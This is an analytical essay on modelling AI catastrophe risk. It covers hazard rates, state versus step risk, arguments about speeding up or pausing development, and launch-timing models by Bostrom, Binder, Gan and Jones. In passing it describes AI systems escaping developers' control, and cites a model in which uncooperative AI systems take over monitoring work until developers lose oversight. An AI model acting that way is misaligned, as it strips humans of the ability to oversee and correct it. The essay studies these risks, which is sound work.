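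The same averaging applies to doubts about whether the danger can end. Someone who is 90% sure that nothing can end it, and otherwise expects an ending rate of 5%, should put the chance of catastrophe at 95%. Permanently halving the hazard rate lowers that chance to 93.3%. For most policies, a 1.7-point cut in the chance of losing control of the future would be an enormous benefit, though a very expensive measure might still not be worth it.

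### How the assumptions can fail

The formula works even if λ and μ vary over time, as long as their ratio stays constant and one of the two events must eventually happen. But we have no particular reason to expect a constant ratio. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, argues that the danger rises with capability, because a more capable model is more likely to pursue goals its developers didn't intend and better able to escape control. Safety research lowers the hazard rate, but nobody has measured by how much.

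Ismam's model has the risk from unaligned AI doubling every five years, a pattern chosen only for demonstration. Suppose the hazard rate starts at 1% a year, and the rate at which something ends the danger stays at 5% a year. The chance of catastrophe is then about 47%, compared with 17% if the hazard rate stayed at 1%. Halving the hazard rate throughout lowers the 47% to 38%. Because the hazard doubles every five years, halving it has the same effect as delaying every level of hazard by five years, so its value depends on how likely a solution is to come in those five years.

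If the danger has a constant chance of ending each year, it could end tomorrow or last a century. Some recent models of AI risk instead assume that it ends when AI reaches a definite level of capability. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) count hazard only during the takeoff period, which runs from when AI fully automates coding to when it beats top human experts at almost every cognitive task. Both assume that the danger is over after that period, for example because an AI that humans still control by then can help align its successors. Both take their 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

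The value of a cut in risk depends on whether the danger lasts for a fixed course of development or may end at any time, at a constant rate. Over a fixed course, a 75% chance of catastrophe means a cumulative hazard of 1.39. Halving the hazard at every stage halves that figure and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 50%, a benefit of 25 percentage points. If catastrophe also has a constant rate, a 75% chance means odds of three to one that it comes before the danger ends. Halving the hazard rate then lowers the chance only to 60%, a benefit of 15 points. The benefit is smaller in this two-rate model because some danger periods last a very long time, and in those even the lower rate usually leads to catastrophe. The two-rate model therefore isn't biased in favour of partial measures.

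**Measures that change both rates.** Given the two rates, the formula is correct whether or not the events are related. But the examples also assume that a measure can change one rate without changing the other. In medicine, *Flexible parametric modelling of cause-specific hazards to estimate cumulative incidence functions* warns that the assumption of independent causes is often unreasonable, and there are plenty of reasons to doubt it for AI too. A rule that keeps dangerous systems out of use might also keep them away from alignment researchers, which could lower the ending rate along with the hazard rate. A safer generation of systems might do better alignment research, so a lower hazard rate would come with a higher ending rate.

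The link between the rates could also make a bad situation worse. EleutherAI's 2026 paper *dynamical models of ai governability* models how people might keep or lose control of advanced AI. In the model, developers depend on AI systems to help them monitor other AI systems. If monitoring falls too far behind, uncooperative systems take over more of the work, and developers lose the tools they were using to keep up. The hazard would then rise as the chance of a good end fell. Early cuts in risk would therefore be worth more than the constant-rate model suggests, and late cuts would be worth less.

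**Other disasters.** Suppose that a pandemic or nuclear war has a 1% yearly chance of destroying humanity while the AI danger lasts, with λ and μ both at 5% as before. The chance that AI causes the catastrophe is then 45%, and halving the hazard rate from AI lowers it by 16 percentage points. Humanity's chance of getting through safely rises by only 13 points, because in some of the futures where the cut prevents an AI catastrophe, another disaster destroys humanity instead. Ismam found the same effect when removing nuclear war from the model. Nuclear war accounted for 0.095 percentage points of risk over the century, but removing it lowered the total by only 0.082.

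The formula assumes that once the danger ends, it never returns. EleutherAI's model gives a reason to doubt this, because it contains no single moment at which humans either secure control or lose it. The model divides the AI labour that builds new AI into cooperative work, which helps humans oversee the next generation, and uncooperative work, which makes oversight harder. Cooperative systems keep producing some uncooperative ones by accident, so developers have to go on finding and correcting them indefinitely. On the central estimates, uncooperative behaviour settles at about 25% of the total. EleutherAI treats 10% as high risk, but halving the rate of accidents would bring the share just under that level.

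Suppose a solution has a 5% chance of arriving each year and, once in place, a 1% chance each year of failing, which would bring the danger back. A new kind of AI system might make the old methods obsolete, or a later government might repeal a ban. Catastrophe is again certain in the long run, but expected survival time is 120 years, compared with 20 if no solution ever came. Permanently halving the hazard rate lowers the chance of catastrophe within a century from 66% to 47%. This 19 percentage point reduction is slightly larger than it would be if the solution were permanent, because a lower hazard rate also protects humanity each time the danger returns.

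## Separating the risk of waiting from the risk of advancing

Slowing AI development postpones more dangerous systems, but it also leaves the current ones in use for longer. Whether slowing down lowers the total risk depends on where the risk comes from. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two sources in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). State risk builds up as long as a given level of technology is in use. Step risk, which some authors call transition risk, comes with each advance to a more capable system, however long the advance takes.

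Asteroids are a simple case of state risk. The chance of a strike by 2030 is higher than the chance of one by 2029, as the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* entry points out. AI can carry both kinds of risk, though the entry calls it perhaps the clearest example of step risk. If a company keeps a misaligned model running for its customers, that is a state risk, because every month gives the model more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows is a step risk.

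Suppose AI has to pass through five levels of capability, one a year, before the danger ends. Assume a state hazard of 2% a year at every level and a step hazard of 5% for each step. The cumulative hazard is 5 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.05 = 0.35, which gives a 30% chance of catastrophe. At half the speed, each level lasts two years, so the state part doubles to 0.20 while the step part stays at 0.25, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 36%.

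So in this example, a slowdown that only spreads the same development over more years makes things worse. Safety work during the added years would have to lower all the hazards by at least 22% to compensate.

### The case for faster progress

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, build a general argument for faster technological progress on state risk. Their catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare, caused by any human technology. Let A be the overall level of technology, and suppose that the hazard rate depends only on that level. Cumulative hazard can then be added up in two ways:

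H = ∫ λ(A(t)) dt = ∫ λ(A) × (1/Ȧ) dA

The first integral adds up the risk year by year, and the second adds it up by level of technology. Ȧ is the speed of progress at each level, so 1/Ȧ is the time spent there. Technology passes through every level once, whatever the speed, so faster progress shortens the exposure at each level without adding exposure elsewhere.

If H is finite, the hazard rate must eventually fall towards zero as technology advances, and speeding up any stretch of progress lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. People living through the speed-up might not believe this, because the hazard rate can climb faster in the short run. But the dangerous period is also shorter, and in this model that always outweighs the faster climb.

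If H is infinite, catastrophe is certain, so a temporary speed-up can't make it more likely. A permanent speed-up might make survival possible. Suppose the hazard rate is 1/A, where A is the level of technology. H is infinite if A grows as 1 + t, but only 1 if A grows as (1 + t)², which gives humanity a 37% chance of surviving indefinitely.

Halting technology forever is eventually fatal in both cases, because the hazard rate stays fixed above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than today's, but humanity would have to go through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

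The claim that faster progress lowers the risk or leaves it unchanged is about the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. Faster progress can still shorten expected survival time, as the paper acknowledges. A society that could stay at a level with a 0.1% yearly risk would last a thousand years on average, compared with about a hundred if it moved quickly to a level where the risk is 1% a year forever.

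### How growing wealth could pay for safety

So far the model gives no reason to expect that more advanced technology will be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reason is that richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. In their main model, A is also the most that society could consume, and x is the fraction it actually does consume, with the rest going to safety or lost to bans on risky products. The hazard rate is:

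λ = c × A^α × x^β

Here c is a constant. Because α is positive, technology makes the world more dangerous if policy doesn't change. The model assumes that β is larger than α, so a society that held its consumption fixed and spent all its further gains on safety could bring the hazard rate down. If β were not larger than α, humanity could survive only by giving up consumption altogether.

A planner then chooses x, weighing consumption today against the value of the future. While society is poor, extra consumption is worth a lot and there is less of a future to lose, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rate rises with technology. Once society is rich, extra consumption adds little to welfare, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption for safety, and the hazard rate peaks and falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after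 the idea that pollution rises and then falls as countries get richer.

The fall is fast enough to make survival possible only if doubling people's consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar by more than half. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think it does, citing standard estimates from macroeconomics.

Faster growth helps here because it makes society rich enough to be careful sooner, and because the prospect of a better future gives the planner a reason to be more careful now. In the paper's simulation, the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today and starts to fall about 25 years from now, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points. Some of the simulation's settings match published estimates, and others were chosen partly to make the illustration clear.

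On those settings, the wealth effect lowers the hazard rate by only 0.4% a year in the long run, so the rate takes over 170 years to halve. That is little help against a danger that arrives within a few years, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster than the 2% a year in the simulation. The effect also depends on people recognising the danger while they can still do something about it.

An even bigger assumption is that a single planner decides how much to give up for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say slowing technology could lower cumulative risk if policy failed badly enough for long enough, and they cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's argument that current policy on existential risk is far from optimal. AI has no such planner. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* can keep racing until disaster is certain, even when each would rather stop if the other did.

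### When protection improves with the calendar

Trammell and Aschenbrenner supply a counterexample to their own argument. Suppose the hazard rate is A × x, but x no longer responds to technology or wealth. It now stands for policies and safety tools that improve with calendar time, so that x = (1 + t)^(−2) however fast technology moves. If technology grows as (1 + t)^k, cumulative hazard is:

H = ∫₀^∞ (1 + t)^(k − 2) dt

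H equals 1/(1 − k) when k is below 1 and is infinite otherwise. With no technological progress (k = 0), H is 1 and the chance of survival is 37%. With k = 0.5, H is 2 and the chance is 14%. Faster progress, at k = 1.5, makes H infinite and survival impossible.

The hazard rate falls towards zero in all three cases, but at k = 1.5 it falls too slowly for the total to stay finite. Faster technology still means less time at each level, but society now reaches each level with less protection than it would have had on the slower path.

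How well this describes AI depends on what limits safety work. If alignment research has to proceed one step after another, as Yudkowsky and Soares claim, protection would depend heavily on how much time passes. The time needed to write laws and train inspectors would have the same effect. If Carlsmith is right that AI systems could do much of the alignment research, protection would also improve with capability. Safety work probably depends on both time and capability, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

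### When speed itself adds danger

Step risk also weakens the case for speed because hurrying may make each step more dangerous, for instance if developers test less or several untried systems appear at once. If every new system carries a fixed risk whenever it arrives, building the same systems sooner doesn't change the total step risk, as in the five-level example.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this by making the hazard rate proportional to Ȧ^ζ, the speed of progress raised to a power. The step risk at each level is then proportional to Ȧ^(ζ − 1). Faster progress raises the total step risk if ζ is above 1, lowers it if ζ is below 1, and leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1. The table compares ζ = 1 with ζ = 2 in the five-level example. When ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the risk of each step. The state hazard is still 2% a year, and all the rates are assumptions.

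| Levels passed per year | Chance of catastrophe, ζ = 1 | Chance of catastrophe, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 42% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 28% |
| 0.25 | 48% | 37% |
| 0.1 | 71% | 64% |

If hurrying adds danger, halving the speed lowers the risk from 30% to 28% even though nobody uses the time for safety research. The safest speed in this case is about 0.63 levels a year. Going much slower than that is worse than not slowing down at all, because the state risk keeps building up.

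The newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth* makes the same point in general terms. In a passage quoted by 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that when hurrying adds danger, the safest growth rate may be finite, but it is above zero as long as there is any state risk. The abstract posted with that version (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) adds that this rate "may easily be high", and that below it, faster growth brings both more consumption and less risk.

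In the 2024 version, the case for speed is stronger still if a planner takes more precautions when progress is faster. Once precautions are under way, a brief speed-up lowers cumulative risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With the simulation's settings, that limit is 5. But the paper warns that its model understates the cost of protecting against many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens covers every laboratory in the area, however many there are, whereas safety equipment has to be bought for each one. Testing AI models for misalignment seems closer to buying safety equipment, since most of the work has to be repeated for each new model.

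If all the risk came from steps, the safest policy would be to stop permanently before the dangerous ones. A permanent halt avoids a step risk that a temporary delay only postpones, which is why Yampolskiy calls for a permanent ban. But a permanent halt is no longer the safest policy if existing systems carry enough state risk.

### Slowing AI alone

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic result covers only a perfectly balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects the hazard rate speeds up together. They say it can be safer to change the mix, for example by supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies that make it easier to engineer pathogens. In a 2PM commentary, Web Smith takes the paper to undermine much of the case for pausing technology: "Waiting does not eliminate risk. It compounds it." That may be right about technology as a whole, but a pause in AI development would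 slow only one part of it, which the basic result does not cover.

During a pause on the most capable AI systems, vaccine research and economic growth continue, and so can alignment research if the rules allow it. Society reaches the next level of AI later, but richer and possibly better prepared. However, capable AI could speed up research in many other fields, so a pause could slow those fields too.

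Slowing AI also leaves humanity exposed for longer to other dangers that advanced AI might reduce. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology as examples. It concludes that delaying superintelligence tends to lower total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others, and tends to raise it otherwise. Bostrom thought the state risks of the world before advanced AI were low compared with the step risk from AI, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a post discussing his book.

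The relative sizes of these risks don't by themselves determine whether a delay is worthwhile, though. If the AI risk is a pure step risk and a delay does nothing to make the step safer, the delay only adds background risk, however large the AI risk is. But a small improvement in safety may be enough to justify a delay. Suppose the step risk from AI is 20% and the background risk is 0.1% a year. A ten-year delay adds about one percentage point of background risk before AI arrives, so it reduces the total risk if it lowers the AI risk below about 19.2%. This calculation leaves out the state risk from AI systems already in use, which could be much larger than 0.1% a year.

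### Gan's model of an AI developer

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* applies the same accounting to a single AI developer. The developer divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research, and safety research. Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of takeoff, when AI fully automates coding, to 1 at its end. More capable models speed up the research that produces their successors, and the supply of computing power keeps growing whatever the developer does. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

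The hazard rate per month is:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S)

The state hazard, h(F), is the monthly hazard of having a model of capability F in use. The step hazard, k(F), is the hazard per unit of capability gained, so it is multiplied by the speed of progress, Ḟ. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which lowers both hazards by the same proportion and continues to do so for every later model. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

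If safety research has produced nothing and development never stops completely, cumulative hazard over the takeoff period is:

H = ∫₀¹ h(F) × (1/Ḟ) dF + ∫₀¹ k(F) dF

The first integral adds up the state hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's change of variables. The second adds up the step hazard and doesn't depend on speed. Gan's step hazard therefore corresponds to ζ = 1, so the model leaves out any extra danger from hurrying.

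Gan puts numbers on the model using a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which the takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures are illustrative judgments, not estimates from data, so anything calculated from them is illustrative too. Gan also assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that, at full speed, half of it goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, while half of the hazard at any moment is state hazard.

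In this scenario, capability rises slowly for a year and then accelerates, covering the upper half of its range in the last three months. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in those three months. The hazard rate starts at about 0.005 a month and ends at 1.20 a month, which would mean a 70% chance of catastrophe if it lasted for one month.

The model also needs a figure for safety productivity, the proportion by which a month of safety research lowers later hazard. In the AI Futures Project's example, a system of outside risk assessments cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats this system as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, with safety research continuing at its usual share of computing power. Fitting the model to the 40% estimate, which is a judgment, implies that each month of that research lowers all later hazard by 8.3%.

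### When safety research achieves nothing

One proposal would slow AI development by setting minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, which leaves less for capability research. In Gan's version, safety research gets 25% and capability research falls from 50% to 7.7%. The takeoff period then lasts 30 months instead of 18. If safety research achieves nothing, the slowdown raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, from 75% to about 80%.

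The accounting identity shows why. The developer takes the same steps as before, so the step hazard doesn't change. But the developer spends longer at each level of capability, which adds about 0.24 to the state hazard and raises the total from 1.39 to 1.63.

The increase is modest for a year's delay because most of the extra time comes early, when the models are least dangerous. Gan's formula for the slowed path implies that the first levels take about 2.5 times as long as at full speed, while the last and most dangerous take only about 1.3 times as long because the developer has much more computing power by then.

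A different rule shows how much the timing of the delay matters. Under this rule, the developer must do its capability research with models that are 21 months old, which slows progress most towards the end, when the models in use are most dangerous. This also uses a year of delay, but if safety research is useless, it raises the chance of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points. If the developer instead moves computing power from customers to safety research and keeps capability research at full speed, useless safety research leaves the risk unchanged.

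Gan proves that any constant cut in capability research's share of computing power raises the risk if safety research is useless or only very slightly productive, provided that some of the levels carry state hazard. The proof of this main result doesn't cover pauses. An early pause can lower the risk in Gan's scenario even when safety research achieves nothing, because computing power builds up during the pause and the developer then passes through the dangerous levels faster.

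The 5.4 points depend on the assumption that half the hazard is state hazard. The same minimum shares would leave the risk at 75% if all of the hazard were step hazard, and would raise it by nearly 10 points if all of it were state hazard. No evidence shows where AI lies between those extremes.

With the even split, the slowdown breaks even when added safety knowledge makes the hazard about 15% lower, on average, than on the full-speed path. At Gan's fitted productivity, that would take about two extra months of safety research at its usual share of computing power.

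## Working out how long a delay is worth

Delaying the launch of superintelligence gives researchers longer to make the launch safe, but it also leaves humanity exposed for longer to everything else that could destroy it. If research removes a fixed proportion of the remaining launch risk each year, the amount removed shrinks every year. At some point, another year of waiting adds more risk from other threats than it removes from the launch.

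### A rule for when to stop waiting

Binder (2021) put this trade-off into what Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calls a minimalist timing model. The launch is a single gamble that either causes a catastrophe or ends the danger for good. Let p be the chance that launching now would cause a catastrophe, and s the proportional rate at which safety research lowers p. The background hazard, b, is the chance per year that something other than the launch destroys humanity first. If p starts at p₀ and the launch comes after t years, the chance of a good outcome, W, is:

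W(t) = e^(−bt) × (1 − p), where p = p₀e^(−st)

Waiting a little longer changes that chance at the rate:

dW/dt = e^(−bt) × [sp − b(1 − p)]

The term sp is the launch risk that research removes per year. The term b(1 − p) is the cost of waiting. It includes the factor 1 − p because a background disaster only takes away a good outcome if the launch would have gone well. Waiting pays as long as sp is the larger of the two. They are equal, and it is time to launch, when:

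p = b/(s + b)

Starting from p₀, the launch risk reaches that level after:

t = (1/s) × ln[p₀(s + b)/b]

If the result is negative, the launch risk is already below the threshold and waiting only makes things worse. For illustration, the table assumes an initial launch risk of 50% and a background hazard of 1% a year.

| Safety progress, s | Launch once the risk is down to | Best wait | Chance of a good outcome |
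|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% a year | 67% (already below it) | None | 50% |
| 2% a year | 33% | 20 years | 54% |
| 5% a year | 17% | 22 years | 67% |
| 20% a year | 4.8% | 12 years | 85% |
| 50% a year | 2.0% | 6.5 years | 92% |

It is worth waiting longest when research progresses at an intermediate rate. When research is very slow, a year of waiting adds more background risk than it removes in launch risk, so waiting is not worthwhile even though the launch is extremely dangerous. Very fast research brings the launch risk down to the threshold within a few years. With these numbers, the wait peaks at about 23 years, when s is a little over 3% a year.

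A long wait can be worth less than a short one. At 2% a year, waiting 20 years raises the chance of a good outcome by only four percentage points, while at 50% a year, waiting a third as long raises it by 42 points.

The best wait also depends heavily on the background hazard, b. If research removes risk at 20% a year, lowering b from 1% a year to 0.1% lengthens the best wait from 12 years to 23, by which time the launch risk is 0.5%. With no background hazard, there would never be a reason to stop waiting. Different actors may use different values of b. A government that fears its own destruction in a nuclear war would count that as background risk even if the rest of humanity survived, so it would accept a more dangerous launch than humanity as a whole should.

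The rule only compares launching now with waiting slightly longer. If researchers expect a burst of progress after a lull, it may be worth waiting through the lull even though launching now is better than waiting slightly longer.

### Bostrom's model for people alive today

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease. Superintelligence might be able to prevent most of those deaths, so delaying its launch could mean many more people die, even without extinction. Bostrom takes a person-affecting viewpoint, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist, and asks which launch date would give them the longest expected lives.

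His simplest model compares launching immediately with never launching. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left, roughly the gap between global life expectancy and the median age. After a successful launch, Bostrom assumes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it lengthens expected lives whenever:

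(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any x below 97%. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the threshold would be 33%.

Launching now is better than never launching if the launch risk is below 97%, but launching later may be better than both, so the 97% figure is not a recommendation. Suppose the risk is 95% and falls by 10% a year. Launching now is then better than never launching, but in Bostrom's timing model the best choice is to wait 15.5 years, by which time the risk is below 19%. In the comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader described the 97% as acceptable. Bostrom replied that this wording could be highly misleading, because the simplest model ignores factors such as how people share the gains and losses.

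The timing model is close to Binder's, with ordinary mortality as the background risk. People face a yearly hazard of death, m₀, of 2.5% before the launch (one in 40) and m₁, about 0.07%, after a successful one. The best moment to launch is when:

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s)

The table shows some of the optimal delays. The figures in brackets apply a discount rate of 3% a year, which means a year of life counts for about 3% less for each additional year in the future.

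| Yearly fall in launch risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None (none) | None (never launch) | None (never launch) |
| 1% | None (none) | None (29 years) | 14 years (76 years) |
| 10% | 8 months (2.6 years) | 9.4 years (11.3 years) | 13.8 years (15.8 years) |
| 50% | 2.6 years (2.6 years) | 3.9 years (3.9 years) | 4.6 years (4.6 years) |
| 90% | 1.3 years (1.3 years) | 1.7 years (1.7 years) | 1.9 years (1.9 years) |

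Discounting future years makes people willing to wait longer, because most of the benefit of a successful launch lies centuries away, while the danger of dying in the launch is immediate. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 present years, and the 40 years people already have are worth about 18. A successful launch therefore offers less than twice what people have now, instead of 35 times as much. By the same arithmetic, the 97% threshold of the simplest model falls to 44%. Discounting barely changes the delays when safety progress is fast, because waiting then loses people little compared with the risk it removes.

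Other assumptions move the dates by smaller amounts. If life after the launch is twice as good as life now, the 11.3-year delay in the table falls to 6.7 years. If people also value each extra year less the more years they already have, the delay rises to 8.4 years. If life after the launch would be far better than life now, discounting starts to favour an earlier launch, because impatient people don't want to wait for the improvement.

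The averages also don't show that people's interests conflict. Old or seriously ill people may not live to see a later launch, and people with a poor quality of life have less to lose, so both groups have reason to prefer an earlier date than young, comfortable people do. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore make the best date earlier.

### How fast people die while waiting

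The model's constant 2.5% annual risk of death makes waiting look worse than it would be over the next few years. About 170,000 of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each day, which is only about 0.8% of the population a year. Remaining life averages 40 years despite this low rate because the death rate among people alive today will rise as the young grow old.

This greatly lengthens some of the shorter delays. With a 20% launch risk that falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula gives eight months. Replacing 2.5% with 0.8% gives about 11 years. That is probably too long, since the death rate among people alive today would rise as they aged, but eight months is much further from the right answer. The correction still counts only people who exist now, so it needs no change in viewpoint.

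Medical progress would make longer delays less deadly for people alive today. Bostrom gives the example of people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. Fifty years of safety research would then expose existing people to no more risk of death than ten years would now. One forum reader complained that the paper never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, even though it would greatly change the answer. Others pointed to cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would justify later launch dates, but noted that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics and that longevity research has been slow.

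### Objections to the viewpoint

Most critics accept the arithmetic but object to what it counts. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström argues that the paper lets Bostrom promote a reckless policy without taking responsibility for it, because he can answer any objection by saying he was only working out what one viewpoint implies. Häggström also complains that the paper measures people's well-being rather than what they want, and that it never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence.

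Häggström is right that the paper sometimes recommends an immediate launch at 95% risk, but in the basic timing model that happens only if safety research makes no progress. If the risk falls by even 0.1% a year, the recommended delay is 17 years.

On the forum, Jan Kulveit objected that existing people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They also want their children to live happily and the world not to end. Bostrom answered that concern for relatives can also favor an earlier launch, since people with elderly parents have a reason to want one. That reply doesn't address the wish for humanity to continue, and Bostrom conceded that addressing it would require an analysis of extinction risk, which he had set aside.

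Another commenter, habryka, argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom said that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting viewpoint as the whole of ethics. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that it is useful to work out separately what each part implies. He added that governments spend much more on their current citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any.

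A reader also objected that the simplest model doesn't count extinction as a loss beyond the individual deaths. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% very long lives. The model scores this the same as a 97% chance that everyone dies, although in the first case the survivors could rebuild. The reader considered the first case horrible and the second worse. Bostrom replied that there may be moral reasons to treat deliberately killing people differently from letting technology advance, even when the expected outcomes match. But that doesn't explain why losing all of humanity should count for no more than losing the same expected number of lives.

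The paper compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. The comparison works for one patient who consents to the risk, but much less well for a decision that a few companies or governments would make for everyone, including people who would rather wait. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself and can at most show what would lengthen existing people's lives under its assumptions.

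### Counting future generations

If future generations count, the end of humanity is a different kind of loss from the death of one person, so b in Binder's rule covers only disasters that would destroy humanity. If this background hazard is 0.1% a year and the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, as in the earlier case, the best wait is 29 years, by which time the launch risk is 0.9%. With the same assumptions about the AI, Bostrom's model gives a best wait of eight months and a launch risk of 18.6%.

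Even modest concern for future generations makes a much longer delay worthwhile. A forum reader reran Bostrom's basic timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for all later generations. In the same case, the delay rose from eight months to 11 years. People would expect to live another 1,008 years instead of 1,120, and by the model's formula the launch risk would fall from about 19% to 6%. If they were willing to give up half of their life expectancy, the delay would be at least 28 years in every case the reader tried.

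Shulman and Thornley point out in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live implies reducing the risk of existential catastrophe even when this demands extreme sacrifices from people alive now, which no democratic government could adopt as policy. They argue that governments don't need this premise, since ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

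### The value of one month

Binder and Bostrom both treat the launch as a single event. In Gan's model the danger is spread over the whole takeoff period, so a pause can come at any point in it. A pause removes the step hazard while it lasts, but not the state hazard. Measured as a reduction in cumulative hazard, the value of a month's pause is:

v = mA − w

Here m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly state hazard of waiting. A pause lowers the chance of catastrophe if the knowledge gained, multiplied by the hazard it protects against, is greater than the exposure while waiting. At the start of the takeoff period, m is 0.0861 (equivalent to lowering all later hazard by 8.3%), A is 1.386 and w is 0.0024, so:

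v = 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.0024 = 0.117

A one-month pause would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. Later months are worth less because research has already removed some of the hazard. A twelve-month pause is worth about 7.5 times the initial monthly value. It would lower cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 0.511, which brings the chance of catastrophe down to 40%.

The fall from 75% to 40% was an input to the model, not a finding. Gan chose the value of m that reproduces the AI Futures Project's 40% estimate, so running the model with the same pause must give 40% again. The 0.117 depends on the same judgment.

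The break-even point is more informative, because it doesn't depend on that fit. At the start of the takeoff period, a month's pause lowers the risk if m is above w/A, which is about 0.0017. So safety research would have to lower later hazard by only 0.17% a month, about a fiftieth of the fitted figure. The break-even point also doesn't depend on the 75%, because A and w would fall in the same proportion if the whole takeoff period were less dangerous. Adding an assumed background hazard of 1% a year would raise it to about 0.23% a month.

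This result depends on Gan's assumption that the first models of the takeoff period are far less dangerous than the last ones. If the models already in use at the start carried ten times as much state hazard and nothing else changed, research would need to be about ten times as productive for the pause to break even. Gan's calculation also assumes that development resumes at its old pace, with no rebound.

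### How much risk a year's delay is worth

All these calculations rely on an exchange rate between risk and delay, which is the largest extra risk of catastrophe that someone would accept to avoid waiting another year. When the launch risk is low, this rate is roughly the background hazard in Binder's model, while Bostrom's basic timing model implies about 2.4 percentage points. Bostrom's figure is high because his model assumes 2.5% mortality.

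People debating AI risk online have offered much lower figures. One would accept an extra 0.1% existential risk to avoid a year's delay, assuming governments were already taking strong action against misalignment. That figure allowed for a roughly 1% chance each year that an outside shock would leave AI development in worse hands. Without that allowance, it fell to 0.002%. Another participant thought society would accept about 0.01% and doubted that any government would knowingly take a 0.1% risk of extinction to get advanced AI a year sooner. A more impatient view in the same debates is that slowing down is worthwhile only if each year of delay removes more than one percentage point of extinction risk. That threshold is close to the 0.8% of people who die each year, so someone might choose roughly that level if they cared only about preventing deaths among existing people and expected superintelligence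 to prevent nearly all of them.

The table applies these rates to a launch risk assumed to start at 20% and fall by 10% a year.

| Risk accepted to avoid a year's delay | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% | 7 years |
| 0.1% | 0.95% | 29 years |
| 0.01% | 0.095% | 51 years |
| 0.002% | 0.019% | 66 years |

The highest rate is 500 times the lowest, but the longest wait is only about nine times the shortest, because each further tenfold cut in risk takes the same 22 years. The longer waits depend on safety research keeping up its pace for decades, which may well not happen.

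In this example, a short delay is worthwhile at every exchange rate in the table, because the first year of waiting removes two percentage points of risk. Even at the 1% rate, the best wait is seven years, longer than the year or two that Gan reports Dario Amodei hopes pacing could gain. But if safety research lowered the risk by only 1% a year, the first year would remove 0.2 points. People who use the 0.1% rate would still wait, while those who use the 1% rate would launch at once.

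### Economic models of acceptable risk

Economists usually price small risks of death by how much people will pay to avoid them. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) uses this method to ask how long society should run an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but might cause human extinction. Each extra year of running it makes everyone richer, but it also gives them more to lose, because richer people value their remaining years more highly relative to further consumption.

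Let g be the growth rate, δ the yearly extinction risk, and v(c) the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, c. Society should keep running the AI until:

v(c) = g/δ

In the United States today, v(c) is about 6. If the AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, g/δ is 10, so society should run it until v(c) has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

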